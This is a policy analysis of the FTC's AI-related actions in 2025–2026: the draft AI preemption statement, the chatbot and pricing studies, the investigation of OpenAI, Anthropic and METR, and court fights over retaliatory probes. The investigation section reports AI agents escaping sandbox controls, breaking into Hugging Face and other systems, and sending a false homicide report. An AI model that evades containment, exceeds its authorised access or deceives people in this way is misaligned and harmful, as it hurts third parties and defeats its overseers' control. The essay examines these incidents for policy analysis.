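In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy that directed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on when the FTC Act overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (Jung, 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*). Trump singled out Colorado's AI law, accusing it of forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. Tech Policy Press points out that the law did not expressly require this. It required measures against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people because of traits such as race or age.

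Trump set a 90-day deadline, which the agency missed in March 2026. On July 1, Ferguson and Meador voted 2-0 to publish a draft for comment. When the FTC announced the draft, it promised that the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The agency had not announced a final version by early December.

In the draft, the commissioners reason that consumers expect an AI system to try to give accurate answers, partly because developers have advertised it that way. A developer that secretly adjusts the answers to serve some other goal may therefore deceive its customers, even if a state law requires the adjustment.

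For example, a company might sell a model that ranks job applicants and adjust it so that it no longer ranks older people lower. An employer who expected the model's best prediction and didn't know about the adjustment could have bought something different from what the company appeared to promise.

This is a plausible account of deception, but it doesn't establish preemption, the displacement of a state law by a federal one. Unless Congress has expressly displaced the state law, a court usually has to find that nobody can obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the agency that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act. Under the draft itself, developers can comply with both laws by telling customers about the adjustment.

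That disclosure would create a marketing problem for a developer, but not a legal conflict. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, the developer would have to "clearly and conspicuously dispel the notion" that its system aims for the best possible answer, and could not hide the warning in its terms of service.

Even a final version would have little legal force. According to IAPP, a policy statement is nonbinding guidance and cannot create preemption that the FTC Act does not already contain. IAPP expects the government to have difficulty if it asks a court to block a state law on this theory. A formal trade rule would have more legal force but takes about seven years. The draft also rests on less law than the agency's best-known policy statements, on unfairness in 1980 and deception in 1983, which summarized settled cases.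 TechFreedom (2026) found that none of the FTC's AI consumer protection cases appears to have ended in a ruling on the merits, even from the agency's own administrative judge. Arnold & Porter (2026) noted that by July Colorado had already revised the law that Trump complained about.

The draft could matter more to AI developers than to states. It covers adjustments made to avoid controversial topics or limit legal exposure, as well as those that serve an ideology. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse or soften some answers, so the FTC could build a case against almost any of them and would have to choose which to pursue. A developer whose chatbot gives answers that the White House dislikes would have reason to worry about being chosen.

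Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Their objection is strongest for political and historical questions, where the FTC would have to decide what counts as an undistorted answer. It is weaker for commercial questions, because most people would want a consumer protection agency to step in if a developer secretly trained its chatbot to recommend an investor's products.

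### Work that continued

The FTC has continued to act against exaggerated claims about AI since the change of administration. In 2025 it approved a final order against Workado, which had misrepresented how accurately its software could detect AI-written text. Holland & Knight describe a "dual approach", in which the agency still pursues companies that lie about their AI but has cut back on cases about what the products can do. That pattern would leave a serious gap if it held for frontier models, since a developer can describe a dangerous product accurately. The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported in September, suggests that the pattern may not hold.

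Congress also gave the agency the new duty of enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The commissioners themselves added a study of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in a 3-0 vote in September 2025. They sent compulsory Section 6(b) orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, asking how the companies test these products for safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and warn parents.

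*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) began with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. Ferguson, as quoted by the FTC, called protecting children online a top priority "for the Trump-Vance FTC" but also said the United States should remain a global leader in the AI industry. Those goals can conflict, for instance if the safest design for teenagers makes a chatbot less popular.

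Nine months later, the FTC still had not published any findings from the study. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the coming report would give lawmakers evidence for their debates about chatbots and inform the agency's enforcement, though he signaled a cautious start. Caution is defensible while the facts are uncertain, but the agency already had answers that the companies were legally required to give, whereas parents and legislators still had to rely mainly on news reports and lawsuits.

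The FTC was already studying personalized pricing in 2024 under Khan, but that study covered only intermediaries that could help other businesses set individual prices. Its early findings described tools that used a shopper's location and browsing history, and the time an item had spent in a virtual cart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026).

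On October 28, 2026, Ferguson and Meador ordered nine companies that deal directly with the public to explain their pricing. The companies were Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The agency called the 2024 approach "mistaken" and said it had "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (2026). The criticism is partly fair, because a consultant can describe the software it sells without knowing what a store charges, but Ferguson himself had voted for the 2024 study.

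In the new study, the commissioners also want to know whether ride-sharing and delivery companies base pay offers on a driver's phone use or history of accepting jobs, and whether they hide some jobs from particular workers. Several recipients, including Delta, JetBlue and Instacart, deny using personal data to set individual prices. The companies have 45 days to answer, according to National Law Review, so the first responses are due around December 12. In August the agency had proposed a policy that would require businesses to disclose personalized pricing clearly, and it took comments until November 21.

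### Party or president

The FTC's priorities usually shift under a new president, so the table compares changes a Republican majority might have made anyway with those that depended on the White House.

| Action | Who asked for it | Who gained or lost | Could a change of party alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of AI investigations begun before 2025 | The White House, in the AI Action Plan | Unknown | Outsiders cannot tell |
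| Release of Rytr, December 2025 | The White House asked for a review of old orders but did not name Rytr | Rytr and makers of general-purpose AI gained; shoppers lost a protection of doubtful value | Largely, because Ferguson had opposed the case in 2024 |
| Draft statement on state AI laws, July 2026 | Trump, by executive order | Developers gained an argument against state laws but also a new legal risk; states have lost nothing so far | Probably not |
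| Cases over false AI claims | No known White House request | Customers gained; sellers who exaggerate lost | There was little change to explain |
| Chatbot study, September 2025 | No known White House request | Parents and lawmakers may gain information; seven companies must supply it | Yes, but a Democratic majority might have done the same |
| Pricing study, October 2026 | No known specific request, though Trump had told agencies to help lower prices | Shoppers and drivers may gain information; nine companies must supply it | Yes, and the subject itself came from Khan |

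The draft on state laws is the clearest product of presidential direction. Ferguson may share Trump's dislike of Colorado's law, but the draft fits poorly with how he and his staff otherwise describe their work. In the Rytr case he objected to stretching Section 5 to cover a new technology. In a 2026 speech Mufarrige, his head of consumer protection, said the agency was focused on enforcing the statutes Congress had specifically assigned to it, rather than on "novel applications of the law". The theory that Section 5 can override state discrimination law is among the most novel in the agency's recent work. They probably would not have worked on it without an order from the president.

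The Rytr reversal is harder to classify than the table suggests. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya cast the three votes for the original order in 2024. By December 2025 all three were gone, and so was Holyoak, which left only Ferguson and Meador. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been in office and voted the same way, the commission would have split 2-2 and the order would have stayed in force. The Republicans could still have won the vote by acting earlier, while Holyoak was there, or by waiting for her successor. A change of party would therefore probably have freed Rytr at some point, but the firings allowed two commissioners to do it in December without a dissent.

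Without dissent on the commission, the public also learns less about the flaws in its decisions. Outsiders know exactly what was wrong with Khan's case against Rytr because Ferguson and Holyoak explained it from inside the agency. Nobody on the commission was left to defend the case in 2025, or to question the draft on state laws in 2026. In November 2024, four months before the firings, TechFreedom had urged all five commissioners to sign a joint statement on the value of keeping two minority members.

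### Khan's politics

Trump's defenders can reply that Khan's priorities were political too. President Biden chose her as chair, and in his 2023 executive order on AI he encouraged the FTC to consider using its powers over the technology. Her majority finalized the Rytr order after Democrats lost the 2024 election, and released the pricing findings in its last days over Ferguson's objection that the work was unfinished. Election timing doesn't distinguish the parties either, since Khan's FTC opened its pricing study in July 2024, less than four months before a presidential election, and Ferguson's opened its own six days before the 2026 midterms.

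The FTC under Khan could also put heavy pressure on a company. Rytr, a small company selling subscriptions for $9 or $29 a month, gave up a product under a legal theory that no court had approved. It had little reason to spend years fighting the federal government. If the theory was wrong, this was an abuse of discretion, and it happened while commissioners still had for-cause protection.

This reply refutes the claim that the FTC was above politics before 2025. It also explains most of the change in the agency's enforcement philosophy, since Ferguson held his views on AI tools before Trump could have rewarded him for them. It accounts less well for how the White House now instructs the agency. Biden encouraged the FTC to consider acting, and commissioners who ignored him would have kept their jobs. Trump, after firing two commissioners, ordered the agency to produce a specific legal document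 by a set date, and the White House told it to reexamine its existing cases.

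## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

The FTC's most important AI investigation began under Ferguson, so the White House's instruction to review older AI cases did not cover it. The agency is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. It is focusing on a series of incidents in which the companies' AI agents entered other people's computer systems without permission. It is also seeking information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

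### The incidents

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, and to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

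OpenAI later disclosed more cases. One of its agents opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics, though the company said the agent saw no personal health data. Other agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Keith reports that OpenAI said these agents read only public information there and compromised nothing.

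Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organizations, beginning in April, from test environments that should have had no internet access. By late September it had reported a fourth case. In October it disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July, according to Infobae. Meta reported one hack and said that Irregular, an outside firm running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake.

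Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible, with at least one exception. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI has said it is investigating.

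Private lawsuits may not settle who was at fault. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026). If other victims don't sue either, a government agency may be the only outsider able to demand the logs.

### When the investigation began

Published accounts differ on when the investigation began. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) cites an FTC official who said the agency had launched it before the OpenAI model went rogue. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said only that the FTC had taken "early steps" before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. In CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic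 and OpenAI*, a senior official says only that Ferguson "had concerns" about the companies before the attack, and that the attack made the issue more urgent. CBS News dates the opening to "this summer".

These accounts are compatible if FTC staff began preliminary work by early summer, before the public knew about the attack, and the attack then made that work a priority. This is the most likely sequence, but the evidence for it is weak. The more detailed accounts all came from unnamed sources on the same day, possibly from the same person. The FTC has not published a start date.

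Even if the investigation did start early, we can't infer from that what the FTC was first looking for. Its later demands also covered marketing and privacy, so the staff may have begun with those subjects and added rogue agents after July.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. The investigation was already under way in July, so it cannot have been a punishment for that. But politics could still have influenced what the agency did in the autumn.

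### Ferguson on blame

Ferguson discussed the incidents at an event in Austin, Texas, on September 25, before the investigation became public. He said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talk of agents that break loose and have their own desires, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He argued that companies describe their systems as out of control, but audit trails then show that the systems followed instructions. He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct", according to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026).

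The comparison fits a hacking test that goes too far, but it is harder to see who gave the instruction when a model reports an imaginary homicide. Ferguson was also speaking almost three weeks before the FTC demanded documents, so it is unclear whose audit trails he had seen.

His theory also raises a problem for products already on sale, because the developer uses the tool in a test but the customer uses it after a sale. Dickinson Wright describes new commercial terms in which a major AI provider makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, with its comparison to pencils, would give that provider some support. But *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that he has also endorsed the view that companies should not release unsafe systems. He has not explained how he would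 divide responsibility between a developer and a customer when both were careless.

Ferguson thinks the government should use the laws it already has. He suggested, for example, that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites experts who warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. According to law firms cited by Cyprus Mail, no court has decided how to establish the intent that the main federal hacking statute requires when a program breaks in without a person directing it. Section 5 does not require intent, which gives Ferguson a stronger legal basis.

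Some members of Congress from both parties want to go further. On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that could make companies that build or run AI agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something.

Ferguson has reason to suspect companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. The exemptions would let the companies agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. If the leading companies agree to slow down, they may also protect themselves from competitors, and strict rules can burden a small rival more than a large one. But asking for both is weak evidence of a company's motive, because a sincere company would make the same request. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and an agreement to slow down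 together could violate antitrust law without an exemption.

### The White House accord

Four days after Ferguson's remarks, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
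2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry for "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

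The accord contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that it does not specify who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will use. If the FTC treats broken commitments as deception, the promise to use an outside auditor would be the easiest to enforce, since a company either has one or does not, while almost any company can argue that its internal controls are "robust".

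The investigation, reported the next day, was consistent with what Trump had already said, though it seemed like a reversal. The previous week he had promised to "only encourage AI" and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". Under that policy, companies write their own rules, and agencies such as the FTC intervene when something goes wrong. The policy also gives the agencies, and the president who directs them, a lot of discretion over when to intervene.

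### From confirmation to testimony

The New York Post first reported the investigation on September 30 and said it had been going on for months. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation the same day but declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Most of the early detail came from an unnamed senior FTC official, who told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide and that the agency planned to demand information and testimony from top developers, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. METR evaluates other organizations' models and is not itself a developer.

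In early October the president's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson helps lead, accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems. It announced that every AI company must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. The legal basis for what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate is doubtful because the Force has no statutory authority.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with the demands told Curi that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC can use incident records to learn what went wrong, but it also needs a company's advertising to establish what the company had promised customers.

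An FTC spokesperson disclosed on October 26 that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic filed its public application to sell stock the same day. The executives would testify to the FTC. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* had mistakenly suggested earlier that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, which summons its own witnesses.

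The table separates what the agency has confirmed from what reporters learned from people they did not name.

| Point | Source | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | FTC spokesperson | The full list of companies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic received document demands in October | FTC spokesperson | The exact text |
| The demands run to more than 50 pages each | A person familiar with them | How far back they reach |
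| Other AI organizations will receive demands | The same person | Which ones, and when |
| METR will receive a demand | A senior FTC official | Whether it has received one |
| Anthropic executives must testify | FTC spokesperson | Their names and the dates |
| People at other AI companies must testify | FTC spokesperson | Whether OpenAI's executives are among them |

OpenAI said that safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the FTC, according to Infobae. Anthropic did not answer a journalist's questions about the October document demands. In its stock filing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

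By early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. On November 30 the leaders of both companies renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing or releases, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

### Ordinary enforcement or political pressure

Any competent consumer protection agency would probably have investigated. The companies had admitted that their models broke into other organizations' systems, and the FTC has long pursued companies with poor data security. Under Khan, it had questioned OpenAI about its security practices in 2023, when the known dangers were much smaller. Concern about the industry also extends beyond Trump's allies. On the day the FTC sent its document demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, accusing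 it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The investigation is also some evidence against the common suspicion that the FTC would go easy on an industry the president wants to promote. In September, Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC nevertheless demanded records about those dangers from two of the country's leading AI companies.

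The suspicion that the FTC chose its targets in retaliation is harder to dismiss. The two companies that received document demands are led by Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives whom NDTV Profit names as pushing for government guardrails while Trump argued for a light touch. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed the most incidents, so a neutral investigator would probably have started with them too.

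Meta is a more useful comparison because it admitted a hack but did not lead the public campaign for rules. Curi found no document demand to Meta in October. The FTC could reasonably give Meta lower priority because it had only one case, which it blamed on a contractor, but the agency has not offered that explanation. The explanation will look much weaker if the FTC never requires Meta to answer similar questions about its hack.

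The best evidence of selective pressure is how the FTC handled publicity on October 26. FTC investigations are ordinarily non-public, but the agency's spokesperson confirmed the demand to Anthropic on the day the company was pitching itself to investors. The spokesperson refused to identify the other companies whose people had received similar demands. If confidentiality was a reason to withhold those names, it was also a reason to withhold Anthropic's.

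The spokesperson's statement could have innocent explanations. The agency had been telling reporters since September that it would seek testimony from executives, and Curi may have asked about Anthropic because she already knew about its demand. Anthropic's filing disclosed the investigation to investors anyway, and the company completed its stock offering in November, so the statement probably did little lasting financial harm. It was still a poor decision, since the FTC could have declined to comment, as it had two weeks earlier when CBS News asked for more detail about the investigation.

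The testimony demand shows that Anthropic is under scrutiny, but judging whether that scrutiny is disproportionate requires knowing what the FTC asked of OpenAI and METR. Curi therefore goes too far in suggesting that the demand appears to confirm Anthropic's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The warning is also weak evidence, because companies selling stock list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors.

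Ferguson told the Austin audience that agents had merely followed instructions, which was a disputed point in an investigation his agency was already conducting. The remark suggests that he had reached a conclusion before his staff had collected most of the evidence. It does not suggest a grudge against Anthropic, because it applied to the whole industry.

The evidence suggests that the FTC opened the investigation as ordinary enforcement. Its treatment of Anthropic since October is more troubling, but a careless press office could explain that just as well as a political motive.

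### The cost of speaking up

Even a fair investigation could make developers less willing to disclose incidents. Anthropic learned about its first three hacks because it chose to search its old test runs. Without that search, it would have had nothing to announce, and the FTC would have had less reason to send it a demand. Another developer with an equally bad record could decide that it is safer not to search its own test runs.

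That developer would be taking a risk, however, because others could discover the incident. Researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI without needing a confession from the company, and a victim can find traces of a break-in on its own servers. Silence protects a company best when the incident did little visible damage, and other developers could learn from these near misses before something worse happens.

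According to Infobae, OpenAI and Anthropic both used METR to analyze safety incidents involving their agents. An evaluator needs access to internal records and frank conversations with engineers to do this well. As with outside compliance reviews, the prospect of an FTC demand gives a company's lawyers a reason to restrict what the evaluator sees, or to hire a firm that puts less in writing.

METR is more likely to be a witness than a suspect, because the law lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant information, and nonprofits fall largely outside the agency's authority to sue. A witness still has to search its files and pay lawyers, which is a bigger burden for a small research group than for OpenAI. The publicity can also hurt METR. Capelouto and Gold describe the FTC as investigating the AI labs "and a prominent safety watchdog", which makes METR sound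 like one of the accused.

The timing was also unfortunate. On September 29 the companies promised the president that independent outsiders would examine their safety controls, and the next day an FTC official named one of the best-known outsiders as a recipient of compulsory demands. Because the accord does not specify who picks the auditors, the companies may do so, and they could easily favor those least likely to produce an embarrassing document.

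So far there is little sign that companies have stopped disclosing incidents. Anthropic revealed the false homicide report in October, after the FTC confirmed its investigation. But that incident happened in July, and Infobae notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some incidents. The delays began before the investigation was public, so fear of the FTC is probably not the main cause. The Force's reporting mandate makes it harder to tell whether later disclosures are voluntary.

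Even so, a company should not escape punishment just because it reported itself. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI admitted responsibility. If disclosure brought immunity, a careless developer could avoid punishment for an accident by publishing a blog post, and its more careful competitors would have spent money on safeguards for nothing.

An incident that a company has already described is also worth investigating, because the company chooses what to include and how to explain it. OpenAI described misaligned models, while Ferguson believes that people gave the instructions, and the difference could determine who is to blame. Investigators can resolve this only with the underlying logs. Exempting METR from demands would create another loophole, because a company could leave its most damaging analysis with METR and keep no copy.

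The objection to immunity is therefore sound, but the FTC can still consider who came forward. It could ask for milder terms from a developer that reported an incident promptly and harsher ones from a developer that hid it. It could also get what it needs from METR with a narrow request for specific records. Ferguson's suggestion about data breaches is useful here. If a developer could get into more trouble for concealing a hack than for reporting it, an honest review of 141,000 test runs would be the safer choice. That would work only if developers believed the FTC would apply the rule to every company, including those on good terms with the president.

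## Whether courts can stop a politically motivated investigation

A company that believes the FTC is investigating it for political reasons can ask a federal judge to stop the investigation. Between August 2025 and May 2026, judges in Washington blocked three of the agency's investigations because the targets would probably prove that the agency was punishing them for their speech. None of the three targets was an AI company or had admitted that its software broke into other people's computers.

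### Retaliation and selective enforcement

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for what they say. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the usual test in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. The target must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing, not just that it could have, even if the target had not spoken.

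To prove selective enforcement, the target must show that the agency left alone others who had done the same thing, and that it singled out the target for an improper reason, such as race, religion or political speech. The first is usually harder to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges showed that all 24 similar cases that one public defender's office closed in a year had involved Black defendants. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to let them see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. An AI developer would have the same difficulty because it cannot see its rivals' incident logs or the FTC's files on them.

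The Court has also given the FTC wide latitude in choosing targets. In 1958, the Court refused to delay an FTC order against one maker of car parts until the agency had acted against its competitors.

*Wayte v. United States* (1985) is an unfavorable precedent for developers that disclose their own accidents. David Wayte wrote to the president and other officials that he would not register for the draft. The government was then prosecuting only men who had reported themselves or been reported by others, so protesters were likely to be among them. The Court upheld the policy because Wayte had not shown that the government prosecuted him for protesting. If the FTC investigated only developers that announced their own accidents, it could offer much the same defense.

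Retaliation is usually a better claim than selective enforcement because the developer doesn't have to find a rival that wasn't investigated. But it must show that officials were retaliating for its speech or some other protected activity. If officials wanted only to help a friendly competitor, the developer would have to claim selective enforcement instead.

### Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog, reported in November 2023 that Elon Musk's platform X was placing major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several companies paused their advertising. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri investigated the group until federal courts blocked them. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC sought budgets, studies of digital advertising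 with the data and code needed to reproduce them, and all communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

Much of the evidence of motive came from Ferguson himself. *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault* (Sullum, 2026) recounts that Ferguson promoted himself for the chairmanship by citing his record of "standing up" to "the radical left". As chairman, he gave senior jobs to several vocal critics of Media Matters. The FTC did not explain its demand until Media Matters sued, and then said it was investigating possibly unlawful advertiser boycotts.

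That explanation has some basis, since competitors who agree to boycott a platform can violate antitrust law, and Ferguson had said so publicly before he became chairman. Under that explanation, Media Matters, like METR, could be a witness, so Sullum's objection that the FTC cannot regulate nonprofits would not apply. But an inquiry into advertisers doesn't obviously require Media Matters' newsgathering files.

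Targets of an FTC demand must ordinarily wait for the agency to seek enforcement in court, but Media Matters sued first, on June 23, 2025. On August 15, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan barred the FTC from enforcing the demand and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to issue such an order before the agency has tried to enforce its demand.

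In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend her order during the appeal. The majority relied on earlier decisions that let judges hear some First Amendment challenges to investigative demands early, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. It also noted that the FTC's demand had not identified any law that Media Matters might have broken. Judge Justin Walker dissented, describing the evidence of retaliation as "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

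The case for early review is strong. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026) points out that the FTC might never sue to enforce a demand. A target that had to wait for that suit could spend years under threat without a hearing. Dreid's *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center in spring 2026, and that Media Matters said the ruling supported its own right to sue early.

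The D.C. Circuit no longer has an appeal to decide. It heard argument on April 13, 2026, and three days later the FTC withdrew its demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a defeat. The timing supports that accusation, but the FTC also dropped its demands to two media-rating services on the same day, which fits its own explanation. On May 4, Media Matters announced a binding settlement. The FTC promised never to send it a substantially similar demand, according to *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (Koenig, 2026).

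In The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*, Media Matters president Angelo Carusone calls the rulings a "roadmap" for other targets. They are useful, but both were predictions about who would win, and the FTC avoided a final appeals court decision by withdrawing. Targets with similar evidence have still succeeded. Three days after the settlement, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked FTC investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, again because retaliation was likely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026).

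An agency can also switch from investigating to suing. In *andrew ferguson*, a collection of critical posts about the chairman, Masnick, Bode and colleagues describe how the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a court faulted its investigation. A lawsuit at least puts the dispute before a judge, but the nonprofit has to pay for a second defense.

### NewsGuard

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, received its FTC demand on the same day as Media Matters. Ferguson had accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. NewsGuard objected but cooperated. It handed over more than 41,000 pages and joined at least ten sessions meant to avoid a court fight, but the staff kept asking for more. In January 2026 NewsGuard petitioned the commission to quash the demand. The commission refused, and NewsGuard sued on February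 6.

It also challenged an FTC settlement that let two large advertising companies merge but, according to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026), barred them from doing business with NewsGuard. The FTC answered that its investigation concerned collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard had mischaracterized Ferguson's remarks.

The FTC withdrew this demand on April 16, too. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, but she left it free to ask again (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker). NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing on October 6 the appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No decision had been reported by early December.

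NewsGuard's experience suggests that cooperation can weaken a later request for an injunction. Media Matters went to court within five weeks, while it still had documents to protect. By the time NewsGuard got its hearing, the FTC had thousands of its documents and no longer had a pending demand that a judge could block.

The settlements may do more lasting damage than the demand. In the April settlement, the three agencies agreed not to steer advertisers' money based on views about the accuracy or ethics of news reporting unless an advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard sells such judgments. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* argues that the demand to NewsGuard violated *Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that forbids officials to pressure third parties into suppressing speech. That rule seems to fit the merger settlement better, because the settlement restricted NewsGuard's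 potential customers. The FTC could put similar pressure on an AI developer by settling with a cloud company on terms that kept the developer's models off its servers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. That label is for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26.

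The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation and both announcements before Lin in California. It had to challenge the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allows to review designations under that statute.

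Lin ruled on August 27 that the measures before her were unconstitutional retaliation, relying heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon had complained in its four-page justification of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had suggested compelling Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, and shortly afterwards a Pentagon official told the company that a deal was "very close".

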